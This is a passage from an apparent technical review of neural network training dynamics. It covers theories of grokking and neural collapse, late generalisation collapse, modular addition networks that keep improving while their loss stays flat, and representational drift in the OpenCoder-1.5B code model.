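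The time scale also depends on how the optimiser applies weight decay. If momentum β accumulates the decay along with the gradient, the time scale is about (1 − β)/(ηλ). A momentum of 0.9 would shorten the 20,000 steps above to 2,000. If the optimiser shrinks the weights directly, as AdamW does, momentum does not shorten the time scale in this way. When Kim varied the settings on a modular addition task, the delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

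The starting point affects the delay much less. Multiplying its component in the grokking subspace by ten adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, time scales. Kim confirmed this logarithmic effect in a synthetic model by enlarging that component without changing any training prediction.

Kim's theory holds the subspace fixed, but a network that learns new features changes which directions affect its predictions, and this made a measurable difference in the modular addition experiment. The theory also does not explain the abrupt jump in accuracy, which depends on when individual held-out answers cross the decision boundary.

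### Collapse that lags behind fitting

In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato connect grokking to neural collapse. They argue that held-out accuracy rises when the features of new images in the same class move closer together, and that weight decay can make this happen long after the network has fitted its training data.

Their first step is a bound on the error rate for new images. Rescale the features so that the longest has length 1. Let v be the average squared distance from a new image's features to its class mean, and let m be the distance from that mean to the boundary with a rival class, counted as zero if the mean is on the wrong side. The probability that the network prefers the rival class is at most

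1 / (1 + m²/v).

Adding this up over the rival classes gives the bound. With ten classes and m = 0.5 for every rival, a spread of v = 0.25 gives a total of 4.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If v falls to 0.0025, the total is 0.089, so at most 8.9% of answers can be wrong. The true error may be far lower, because the calculation includes scatter in every direction as if it all pointed towards each rival.

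Sakamoto and Sato use the 1/√n bound described earlier to relate v to the spread on the training images. Their main experiments used 1,000 images, or about 100 per class, so the bound is unlikely to guarantee much in those experiments.

Their second step compares two times. It builds on Jacot and colleagues' proof that weight decay gradually removes scatter within classes. Leaving out constants, training brings the loss below ε₁ within about

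(1/η) ln(1/ε₁)

steps, and it brings the spread on the training images down to about ε₁ + ε₂ within

(1/(ηλ)) ln(1/ε₂).

Only the time to collapse depends on weight decay. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and both targets at 0.01, the formulas give 46 steps for fitting and 92,000 for collapse. Halving λ would double the time to collapse without changing the time to fit. However, the proof gives only upper limits for both times, so collapse can lag behind fitting but doesn't have to.

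To test the theory, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images with AdamW. They multiplied the usual initial weights by eight, following *Omnigrok* (2022), which attributes grokking to a weight vector that is too long at initialisation. Above a certain length, many weight settings fit the training data without generalising, and weight decay takes time to reduce the length. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps. By that point, training accuracy was 100% and held-out accuracy had reached 88%.

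The spread of features within classes, divided by the squared length of the longest feature vector, fell when held-out accuracy rose rather than when the network first fitted its training data. This held at every strength of weight decay tested, and stronger decay made both changes happen earlier. The features of held-out images also drew together, which answers part of Hui and colleagues' objection that we can infer little about new images from collapse on training images. Results on FashionMNIST were similar.

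Other networks showed no lag. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, held-out accuracy rose together with training accuracy, and the features were already well collapsed when the network first fitted its data. Neither a small vision transformer nor transformers trained to classify short texts grokked. These runs are consistent with the theory, which allows collapse to happen early, but they suggest that a long lag needs unusual conditions. *Omnigrok* describes its image experiments as slightly non-standard and the effect in them as relatively weak.

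The choice of measure is another weak point. Ting Han and colleagues (2025) found that neural collapse appeared before generalisation, and that the flatness of the loss followed held-out performance more closely. Sakamoto and Sato reply that Han's measure also responds to the separation between class means, which increases while the network fits its data. But in their own vision transformer, the ratio of the spread within classes to the separation between them followed held-out accuracy better than the spread alone, which did not follow it. The measure that matches generalisation varies from network to network, and none of these experiments changed the spread while holding everything else fixed.

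Sakamoto and Sato exclude modular arithmetic because they consider it closer to regression than to classification, although Power and colleagues presented the possible answers as unrelated symbols, as a classifier treats its classes. The link between grokking and neural collapse therefore remains untested on modular arithmetic, the task where grokking was first named.

### Whether collapse compresses information

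Sakamoto and Sato use the same measure of spread to explain a second late change. According to information bottleneck theory, good features keep only the information in an input that helps predict its label. Some researchers have reported that networks first gain information about their inputs while fitting the data and then lose the irrelevant part.

This claim needs care, because a network that maps continuous inputs to exact features can keep an infinite amount of information about them. Two images whose features differ only in the tenth decimal place are still distinguishable. Sakamoto and Sato therefore add random noise with standard deviation σ to the rescaled features. They proved that the information the noisy features contain about the image, beyond its label, is at most

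v/(2σ²),

measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. With σ = 0.1, reducing the spread v from 0.25 to 0.0025 lowers this limit from 18 bits to 0.18 bits. With σ = 0.01, the same collapsed features have a limit of 18 bits again. How much information collapse can be said to remove depends on the amount of noise, which the researcher chooses. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that a refit could recover the original classes from nearly collapsed features.

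In the MNIST experiments, the estimated surplus information fell as the spread fell, and it fell sooner with stronger weight decay. Because information is difficult to estimate in many dimensions, Sakamoto and Sato first reduced the features to four dimensions. Some of their estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. A second measure of dependence, which does not require this reduction, showed the same overall pattern. The pattern also appeared in a ResNet18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 with ordinary initial weights, which suggests that this kind of compression does not need the unusual conditions that produced grokking.

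### Grokking without weight decay

A weak signal in the data can also produce a long delay. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study examples with a label y of 1 or −1. One feature of each example equals εy, where ε is small, so the feature always determines the label but is weak. The other features are random noise unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the weak feature by a product of two weights, uv, and gives each noise feature its own weight.

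One experiment used 400 training examples and 360 noise features. Chance correlations with that many features are enough to classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but they leave about a tenth of the original squared loss. The model must use the weak feature to remove the rest. This feature's contribution to the output, θ = εuv, at first grows at a rate proportional to ε, so a signal ten times weaker takes about ten times as long to learn. Held-out accuracy stays low in the meantime.

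The cause here is slow minimisation of the training loss, which keeps falling after training accuracy has levelled out. Movement along the zero-loss set is a different mechanism, but the two can look the same from the accuracy curves alone.

Adding weight decay to this model can prevent generalisation altogether. Training with decay λ brings θ to

1 − λ/(εq),

or to zero if that is negative, where q is the share of the squared loss that the noise features cannot remove, about 0.1 in this experiment. The model needs θ to be at least 0.83 to reach 95% held-out accuracy. With λ = 0.001 and a signal of ε = 0.1, θ ends near 0.9 and the model passes. With ε = 0.01, θ ends at zero and the model never generalises, however long it trains.

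Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their transformer without regularisation, but Power and colleagues observed it in a million-step run without weight decay. Gradient noise may sometimes help, as label noise did in Blanc and colleagues' matrix experiment.

### When longer training makes predictions worse

Moving to shorter weights improves predictions only if the shorter solution is closer to the rule the model is meant to learn. Musat's model ends up adding correctly because addition gives both inputs the same weight, as the shorter solution does. If the rule had been "twice the second number", the weights would have been almost exactly right after about ten steps, when they were near (0, 2). Weight decay would still have moved them to (1, 1), and the error on new inputs would have risen for hundreds of steps while the training loss stayed close to zero.

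Real networks can also lose held-out accuracy after gaining it. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on a subset of MNIST for ten million steps without weight decay. Held-out accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around one million. It then dropped to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this drop "anti-grokking" and also report it in a transformer trained on modular addition. The MNIST network had kept some of what it had learned, since guessing among ten digits would give only about 10%, although they describe the drop as a return to chance.

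A proposed warning sign of falling held-out accuracy is the presence of "correlation traps" in a layer's weights. The test for them shuffles the entries of the weight matrix, which should destroy any learned pattern, and checks whether the shuffled matrix still amplifies some direction far more than random matrix theory predicts. This can happen when a few entries are much larger than the rest. The number of traps increased as held-out accuracy fell, and in the MNIST network some traps corresponded to individual training images that the network had memorised. The test needs only the weights and no data. But the evidence is mainly that the two changes happened together, so the traps may be a symptom of the decline and not its cause.

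Weight decay reduced both the traps and the loss of accuracy in the MNIST network, but it does not prevent every late decline. Varma and colleagues had earlier described "ungrokking", in which a network that has already generalised loses held-out accuracy when it trains further on a smaller dataset. They attribute this decline to weight decay, which favours memorisation when the dataset is so small that memorising it takes smaller weights than keeping the general solution.

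## Modular addition networks that learn while the loss stays flat

Grokking experiments often leave it unclear whether the training loss was flat, because a loss close to zero may still be falling. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a stricter test, asking whether a network that already gets every training example right can begin to get new ones right while its cross-entropy stays level well above zero. Their networks learned modular addition, mainly with p = 31, which gives a table of 961 sums.

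### A level loss with every answer right

In the main experiment, the loss stayed near 1.5. A network can have this loss and still be right every time, for example if it always gives the right answer a probability of 0.22 and each of the 30 wrong answers 0.026, because its prediction is the answer with the highest probability.

Training would normally lower this loss by enlarging the readout, but weight decay limits the readout's length. Each update multiplies the readout by 1 − ηλ and then adds a step of length η, so its length settles at or below 1/λ. With λ = 0.2 the limit is 5, and the readout had almost reached it before the plateau began.

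The researchers applied the 10% tolerance from the first section to the raw loss at every update, so even a spike lasting one update would have counted.

### Steps that do not shrink with the gradient

The optimiser was unusual. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix, which can be broken down into perpendicular directions with different strengths. The hidden layers followed the rule

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηP/√r,

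where P is the downhill gradient with all its nonzero strengths set to 1, and r is the number of such directions. Dividing by √r gives every step the length η. If a gradient has strengths of 3 and 0.01, this rule moves the weights equally far in both directions, whereas ordinary gradient descent would move them 300 times further in the first. The readout took a simpler step, its gradient divided by its own length. The hidden-layer rule is an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that some developers use for large language models.

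The steps are the same length whether the gradient is 0.000001 or 1. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* shows how such steps can keep the loss from falling below a certain level. For example, if the loss is z₁² + 0.001z₂² and each step has length 0.3, the first weight, z₁, can end up jumping between 0.15 and −0.15, which keeps the loss at 0.0225 or above. If the second weight, z₂, is still at 1, it adds only 0.001 to the loss. It shrinks by about 0.2% per step, so it takes about 500 steps to fall by a factor of 2.7, and the loss looks flat throughout. Plain gradient descent with a suitable learning rate would bring this loss to zero.

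### The Fourier fraction and the refit

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan followed the features by measuring how much of the hidden units' variation depends only on the sum a + b. They averaged each unit's output over the 31 pairs with the same sum, then divided the variance of those averages by the unit's total variance, pooling all the units. This ratio, the Fourier fraction, is 1 for a unit that responds only to the sum and 0 for a unit that responds only to the first number.

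A good solution can have a fraction well below 1. Suppose a unit squares the sum of two waves, one for each input, with angles x and y:

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½cos 2x + ½cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

Only cos(x + y) depends on the sum. It contributes 0.5 of a total variance of 1.25, so the fraction is 0.4.

A high Fourier fraction doesn't prove that a network can generalise, either. A network could have one hidden unit per answer, active on the training pairs with that answer and silent on every held-out pair. If 80% of the table is training data, its Fourier fraction is about 0.8, although its features carry no information about held-out sums. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) point out in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* that averaging a network's features over all inputs with the same answer can give even a pure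 lookup table perfect accuracy.

A refit avoids this problem. At regular intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did a refit using only the training pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the held-out pairs. The refits did not affect training. A refit would fail on the lookup-table features described above.

### Twenty runs on a window fixed in advance

The main experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The researchers used 48 development runs to choose its settings and the window from update 4,500 to update 12,000. An earlier search of 96 runs had found no suitable settings. The researchers then drew 20 new sets of starting weights and 20 new random splits of the table into 768 training pairs and 193 held-out pairs.

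| Measure | Update 4,500 | Update 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out accuracy | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Length of the hidden layer's weights | 128.9–130.5 | 57.4–57.7 |

Every run classified all its training pairs correctly at every update in the window, and the loss varied by 6.33% to 7.81%. The refit first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in all 20 runs. The networks themselves reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665, about 3,000 to 5,000 updates later. At update 6,000, the refit was above 70%, while no network was above 5.7%.

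Guessing would get about six of the 193 held-out pairs right, so an accuracy of zero means the network was systematically wrong on them. The features seem to have improved mainly by losing unhelpful variation. During the window, their total variance fell to about a fifth of its starting value, while the part that depends on the sum grew by only 22–31%. The features shrank while the refit's penalty stayed fixed, so the refit's early success could reflect changes in their scale as well as their pattern.

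Weight decay probably caused much of this. The hidden layer started with very large weights, and decay alone would shrink them by a factor of 2.7 every 2,200 updates or so. Their squared length fell about fivefold during the window. Only the cross-entropy plateaued, and a measure that also included the size of the weights would have changed steadily.

The loss fell by 1.5–3.4% while the networks' held-out accuracy climbed from 10% to 90%, so ordinary loss reduction could have caused the climb. The researchers tested this with p = 23. A run passed if its loss stayed within 0.5% of its running maximum until held-out accuracy reached 90%, and ended no lower than it began. They had decided beforehand that 18 of 20 runs must pass, but only ten did.

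They then registered a second test that followed the climb only to 50%, and all 20 new runs passed it. The loss never fell more than 0.05% below its running maximum and ended 3.8–5.9% higher than at the start of the window. So the first half of the improvement did not require a falling loss, but the evidence for the second half is weaker.

### Two proofs from constructed starting points

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved two theorems about networks with one hidden layer. Both apply to a limited period of training that starts at, or very close to, specially constructed weights.

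The first applies to any prime p of at least 101. The training set contains the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square in arithmetic modulo p, which is just under half the table. With p = 7, for example, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, so (3, 5) would be a training pair and (3, 6) would not. The theorem says that for suitable learning rates and starting weights:

- every training answer stays right, and the loss varies by less than 0.45%
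- held-out accuracy goes from 0% to 100%
- the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998.

The loss stays within about 0.02 of ln p, the loss of a uniform guess, so the network is right by only a tiny margin. The construction has three groups of hidden units. One computes the sum correctly from the start. Another has no effect on the answers but adds variation unrelated to the sum, and the third is active only on held-out pairs, where it pushes the output towards wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks the last two groups until the first outweighs them. Training therefore uncovers an existing solution, and the theorem doesn't explain how training could find one.

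The second theorem is closer to the experiment in two ways. Each pair has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and the loss can stay within 5% of any chosen positive level, however small. The refit is accurate on held-out pairs from the first update, while the network becomes accurate only at the end. This holds with probability at least 1 − 2/√p over the random split when p is large enough, but the proof doesn't give an explicit threshold. The starting weights depend on the training data. The features can already represent every function of the two inputs, and the refit improves because it selects a better one.

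The widths are also far from practical. At p = 101, the first theorem needs 515,302 hidden units, and the second theorem's formula would give about 102 million.

The researchers tried the first theorem's training set with ordinary random starting weights, p = 101 and 512 hidden units. By update 40,000, the refit got every held-out pair right, while the network itself got 25–47% of them. The loss stayed within about 1.5% of ln p, its value under uniform guessing. But training accuracy was only 76–84% when the refit began to succeed, so this plateau came before the network had fitted its data.

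### Deeper networks

For networks with two to five hidden layers, the researchers chose the window by a rule instead of fixing it in advance. The rule picks the stretch around the loss's late peak where the loss, averaged over pairs of updates, stays within 3%. A run passed if this window contained at least three quarters of the climb in held-out accuracy from 10% to 90%, the last layer's Fourier fraction rose by at least 0.02, every training answer checked was right, and final held-out accuracy was at least 99%.

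| Hidden layers | Setting | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | p = 31 | 34 of 40 |
| 3 | p = 31 | 40 of 40 |
| 4 | p = 31 | 39 of 40 |
| 5 | p = 31 | 38 of 40 |
| 4 | p = 23 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 | p = 31, layers twice as wide | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | p = 31, normalised gradient steps | 0 of 20 |
| 3 or 4 | p = 47 or 61, retuned | 9 of 160 |

The high pass rates at three to five layers depended partly on tuning. For each run, the researchers first trained a preliminary copy and recorded when its held-out accuracy reached 10%. They used that time to set the last hidden layer's learning rate, then restarted from the same starting weights and data split. At four layers, all 20 runs passed with this tuning, but only five of the same 20 passed with a fixed rate. At two layers, adding bias terms, the constants that most networks include in their layers, cut the number of passes from 34 to 18.

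The runs with normalised gradients are the most informative control. Their steps also had a fixed length but kept the relative strengths of the gradient's directions. These networks still generalised, but their loss kept falling as they did, so fixed-length steps alone are not enough to produce the plateau. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers had tuned the settings for the other rule.

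At p = 47 and 61, 155 of the 160 runs passed a looser test, which allows the loss to rise but not to fall more than about 3% below its running maximum. When the networks trained on only half the table, the typical loss more than doubled during the improvement, though from a very low level. These runs show that a network can learn without its loss falling, but their loss was not flat.

### Transformers with one and two blocks

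The researchers also trained a one-block transformer on 20% of the table for p = 113. Because a + b equals b + a, a network that has memorised one order can often answer the other. When the transformer first fitted its training data, it typically got 28% of held-out pairs right if the reversed pair was in the training set, but only 0.06% if it was not. The researchers therefore also scored the second group separately.

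In the original setup, the loss fell by 7–10% as held-out accuracy rose. The researchers then multiplied all the scores by an output gain, which started at 2 and slowly decayed towards 1. Lowering the gain makes the network less confident but doesn't change which answer has the highest score. With the gain, the loss rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy climbed, and all ten runs passed a test similar to the one for deeper networks. Held-out accuracy ended at 99.9% or more with or without the gain, so the gain didn't prevent the network from learning. However, the researchers engineered the rise in the loss by adding the gain.

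The ordinary refit gave no early warning, reaching 50% held-out accuracy about 1,200 updates after the transformer did. It gives equal weight to all 56 frequencies that could describe the answer, but the transformer had learned features for only 7 to 13 of them by then. A refit restricted to the eight strongest frequencies led the transformer by about 700 updates. A refit can therefore perform poorly because the fitting method is unsuitable, even when the features are useful.

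Transformers with two blocks failed the test in all 25 runs, across four settings. In the ten runs with the same share of training data, the networks at first learned as they had with one block, and held-out accuracy reached 99%. Between 1,400 and 5,700 updates later, they began to get training pairs wrong. At their worst, they got between 45 and 438 of the 2,553 training pairs wrong, and six runs finished with held-out accuracy below 99%.

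A plausible cause is that the training steps never shrink. Cutting the feature layers' step size to 30% of its previous value after the climb kept every training answer correct in three exploratory runs, but freezing the gain did not.

Janati and colleagues found a similar late failure with a different cause. They trained one-block transformers with the practical version of Muon on the hidden layers and AdamW on the rest, and accuracy repeatedly collapsed after grokking. Computing the cross-entropy more accurately, to reduce rounding error, prevented the collapses in all five runs through step 100,000. Cutting Muon's learning rate tenfold prevented them in none of five runs, although Muon's steps had hardly changed as the gradient shrank. In the collapses they examined, a single AdamW update had damaged the readout, and new readouts fitted to the training data still got 98.2–100% of held-out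 answers right. Rounding error is a less likely explanation for Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's failures, since they used 64-bit arithmetic.

### How far the result reaches ordinary training

The 20 main runs are enough to refute the claim that a network has stopped learning once its training cross-entropy is flat. They don't show how often networks keep learning during a plateau, because the researchers searched for settings in which this would happen.

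Hidden progress also appears in experiments with more common training methods, but with different kinds of plateau. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, studied ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights. In one example, the network's features aligned almost completely with the relevant directions within 200 updates, and the error of a refit fell from 0.83 to 0.46, while the network's own loss stayed near its starting value of 1. This plateau came at the start of training, before the network had fitted anything.

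*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many randomly chosen dimensions of the features are needed to keep the classes separable during grokking. The number fell gradually, and 5–50% of its total fall on held-out data came before held-out accuracy began to rise. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that none of its 95 runs generalised before its measures of the features had changed. These results support the idea that features improve before answers do, but not that the loss stays flat in the meantime.

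Chou and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about results from artificial setups. In the MNIST example from *Omnigrok*, with enlarged starting weights and only 1,000 training images, the features got worse before held-out accuracy rose. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, held-out accuracy rose without the delay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's main experiment also starts with a greatly enlarged first layer, so its long delay may also be uncommon in practice.

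It is also uncertain whether the effect would persist with Muon as developers use it, with momentum, small batches and an approximate version of the step. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* reports that, in deep networks trained to imitate another network, both the usual approximation and the tested momentum settings disrupted the pattern of features improving while the loss stayed flat. When gradient descent or Adam trained the first layer instead, the loss fell.

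## A code model whose neurons keep changing after its behaviour settles

The networks in the previous section were small, and the researchers had searched for settings that would produce a plateau. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model that writes code, over two trillion tokens of its training. Wilam tracked the neurons that respond to each of 169 elements of Python to see whether they eventually stop changing. These neurons were still changing at the end, even for elements whose most predictable uses the model had learned in the first 4% of training.

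### Representational drift in brains and artificial networks

Representational drift happens when the set of neurons that carries out a function changes but the behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists observe it by recording the same neurons in an animal for weeks or months. A neuron that was active in one part of an enclosure may later become active in another part, although the animal performs as well as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reports that drift has been found in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. It is fastest in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form new memories. But bats on fixed flight routes have very stable neural responses to their position, and some neurons in monkeys that respond to faces stay the same for months.

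Changes count as drift only if they accumulate. A neuron that responds less one day because the animal is less attentive, and recovers the next, has not drifted.

Artificial networks can drift because different weights can compute the same function, as when the features and the readout rotated together in the earlier three-class example. With two hidden units, a quarter turn can change an input's features from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the second neuron is now active for that input instead of the first.

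In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov calculated how fast SGD produces such rotations once the network has learned its task. As with label noise, random examples keep pushing the weights slightly off the set of best solutions, but here the weights move along the set in a random direction. The variance of their distance from the set is proportional to the learning rate η, and the average squared movement along the set per step is proportional to η² times that variance. The drift rate is therefore proportional to η³, so halving the learning rate makes drift eight times slower. Representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly than those of rare ones. By their formula, the representation of an input that makes up half of all training examples drifts at about 46% of the rate of the others.

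Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found this in four kinds of network with different learning rules. In one of them, raising the variance of the ignored inputs from a quarter to half that of the relevant inputs makes the drift six times faster.

Drift can have a direction as well. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a small network to predict what an agent in a corridor would see next, and added noise to every update. The loss soon levelled out, but the share of hidden units that were active kept falling for far longer. They distinguish three overlapping phases:

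- learning, in which performance changes
- directed drift, in which performance is steady but overall activity still changes
- null drift, in which only the roles of individual neurons change.

Without noise, the network stopped changing under plain gradient descent once the loss levelled out. Recordings of mouse hippocampus from four laboratories showed a similar fall in the number of active cells, while the cells that stayed active became more informative about the animal's position.

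Behaviour stays stable only if the later layers adjust to the drift. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a simulation in which performance got much worse when the hidden weights drifted at random and the readout stayed frozen. When the whole network kept learning, the readout continually realigned with the features and performance stayed steady.

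### How Wilam identified the neurons

Wilam calls each of the 169 elements a construct, which is either a named piece of Python's grammar, such as the keyword that starts a "for" loop, or the name of a built-in function, such as "len". The neurons are the 147,456 hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of OpenCoder's 24 layers.

For each construct, Wilam generated two sets of prompts. One contained the construct in its grammatical role, such as the word "for" at the start of a working loop, and the other contained the same word outside that role, such as in a comment. A neuron's score is its average activation on the first set minus its average on the second, divided by its usual spread on ordinary code. A neuron that responds to the word "for" wherever it appears therefore scores close to zero. The construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the highest scores, or 7,373 neurons. Carriers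 respond strongly to the construct, but the model may not need them, so Wilam tested that separately.

Any change in the prompts also changes which neurons make the top 5%. To measure this noise, Wilam generated every set of prompts twice, with the same core structures but different surrounding code. At a single point in training, the carrier sets from the two versions shared about 84% of their members, compared with 5% for random sets. Wilam treated the other 16%, about 1,180 neurons, as noise and subtracted it from every measured change in membership. This correction accounts only for the effect of the surrounding code, because both versions used the same eight core structures per construct.

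The measurements cover 35 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens. The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart up to 84 billion tokens and further apart after that. The learning rate stayed constant, so a falling rate can't explain any slowing in the results.

### Flat loss on part of the task

Python's grammar sometimes allows only one next token. For example, a colon must follow "for x in y". Wilam tracked the loss at these positions, and at others where the grammar allows only a few continuations, for the 16 constructs that have such positions. This gave 24 loss curves.

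Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, 15 of the 24 curves fell. Over the remaining 96% of training, 20 were flat, four rose and none fell. A curve counted as flat if it changed by no more than 10% of the drop it still had left, or by no more than one unit of noise if that was larger. Under the strictest tolerance Wilam tried, 14 curves counted as rising. This is good evidence that the loss stopped improving at these positions, though it may have worsened slightly.

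The model as a whole had not reached a plateau, because its loss on its training corpus was still falling. It had not even finished learning everything in the test prompts. When a loop introduces a variable name, the model has to predict that name again later in the loop. Its loss on that prediction fell from about 6.0 to 2.5 nats (the units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), still far above the lowest possible value. Training on the rest of the corpus therefore kept changing the weights that the settled constructs also use. The theory of drift, by contrast, assumes that the network has finished learning its whole task.

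Wilam describes the gradient from the fully determined positions as silent after 84 billion tokens, which seems too strong. The loss at these positions was about 0.09 nats, or a probability of about 91% for the right token, so individual examples would still have produced a gradient.

### Growing reliance on changing neurons

Wilam tested whether the carriers matter by removing them and measuring how much the loss rose at the same grammatical positions. The table compares this rise with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

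| | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median extra loss, in nats | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.02–0.14 | 0.03–0.66 | 0.10–0.70 |
| Constructs whose carriers mattered more than all 320 random sets | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 0.67. The model clearly relied on the carriers by the end. The growth after 84 billion tokens is less certain, because the last two intervals overlap almost completely and the count in the last row did not change. The size of the effect depends on how the scores are standardised, and one alternative gave 0.73 nats at the end instead of 0.40.

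Meanwhile, the carriers kept changing. Early in training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed in 54% of a typical construct's carriers, on top of the 16% due to noise. By 84 billion tokens, this excess had fallen to 19%. For checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, the excess fell from 40% at 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end of training.

The result was nearly the same at five cutoffs other than 5%, and the full list of scores, with no cutoff, also kept changing. A strict 5% cutoff alone could exaggerate the change, because a neuron can cross it after a small change in its score.

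Across the 14 constructs that allowed the comparison, only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. This is about the same as the typical overlap between two different constructs. Removing the old carriers from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did (interval −0.01 to 0.42), so they may still have had some effect. That effect was 0.28 nats weaker than that of the current carriers, a statistically clear difference.

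The constructs remained easy to recognise from the model's activations. A refit on those activations had a median accuracy of 99.8% to 99.9% at the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran this test.

### Would the test have detected settling?

Before reading the data, Wilam predicted that the carriers of most constructs would settle during training. The test compared each checkpoint with a later one and counted a construct as settled once it kept at least 70% of its carriers from then on.

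Under the first version of this rule, 12 constructs appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, at 1.527 trillion tokens. This was an error, because checkpoints near the end of training have only close neighbours to compare with, and closer checkpoints always look more alike. Wilam then tightened the rule, and no construct passed. The published figure of 0 out of 169 thus comes from a rule revised after the data were collected. The revision matters little to the main conclusion, because 157 constructs failed even the original rule.

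A result of zero is informative only if the test can detect settling when it exists. Wilam therefore added artificial settling to the measured curves at five points in training, between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and ran the revised rule on them. The rule detected over 99% of the abrupt cases at every point. It also detected over 99% of the gradual cases that began by 500 billion tokens, but none that began at 1 or 1.5 trillion. When Wilam added no settling, the rule detected none.

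The test could therefore miss constructs that began to settle gradually after 500 billion tokens, which is only a quarter of the way through the run. The steady slowing of the change is consistent with gradual settling, and the carriers might stabilise if training continued longer. Wilam's data show that they had not stabilised by two trillion tokens, when the typical change over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about twice the noise.

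### Neurons that return and weights that partly backtrack

Wilam counted 18 million cases of a neuron leaving a construct's carrier set between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57% of them the neuron later rejoined the same set. Only 17% of comparison neurons, which were outside the set at the same moment, ever joined it. Noise explains little of this movement, because in 92.5% of departures the neuron's score fell by more than the scores differed between the two versions of the prompts.

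The set as a whole did not return to an earlier state. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at every checkpoint was most similar to the one at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that the neurons carrying it at any moment are a changing sample from that pool. Part of the change is therefore temporary fluctuation, which the neuroscientists' definition excludes. But the sets at 84 billion tokens and at the end overlapped little, so other changes did accumulate.

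The weights showed a similar mixture. Optimisers like Adam move a weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. If the steps were independent, D of them would move it by about η√D. With OpenCoder's learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 0.047 over 25,000 steps. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the movement over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was 65% of this prediction early in training and 30% late. Later steps therefore increasingly undid earlier ones, as in sub-diffusion.

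Wilam calls this a confined walk. The prediction assumes an Adam-like optimiser. OpenCoder's developers did not specify their optimiser, but the fall from 65% to 30% does not depend on the exact size of a step. The lengths of the three weight matrices grew by 81% to 89% over the run, so the weights did not stay in one place. The carriers' weights moved about as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, so unusually fast changes in the carriers' own weights do not explain the turnover.

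Some of the change was directional. The average response to a construct shrank for 148 of the 169 constructs. For 90 of those, it stopped shrinking, mostly between 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, while their carriers kept changing. This resembles the shift from directed to null drift in Ratzon and colleagues' network, though here the model was also still learning other things. About 80% of construct pairs also came to share fewer carriers.

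### The annealing branch

The developers also trained a branch of the model with a falling learning rate, a procedure called annealing. The branch started from the main run at 1.57 trillion tokens and ended at 1.67 trillion, about 24,000 steps later. For all 169 constructs, the carriers changed more slowly on this branch than on the main run over the same number of steps.

The theory of drift predicts this, but the developers changed the mix of training data at the same time, so Wilam can't tell which change slowed the carriers. The branch was also too short to show whether the carriers settled.

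The loss at grammatical positions improved for some constructs. Of the 23 curves comparable with the main run, seven ended more than one unit of noise below their earlier plateau, so the model could still reach a lower loss in those cases. Either the constant learning rate had kept the loss up, as in Wen's river valley, or the new data helped.

### Five possible causes

Wilam discusses five explanations for the changing carriers, in an account formed after seeing the results. The first is free diffusion, in which gradient noise moves the weights at random along directions that don't affect the loss. This predicts a steady speed at a constant learning rate, but the change kept slowing. Noise could still be the cause, because drift in Ratzon and colleagues' network also slowed over time even though noise caused it.

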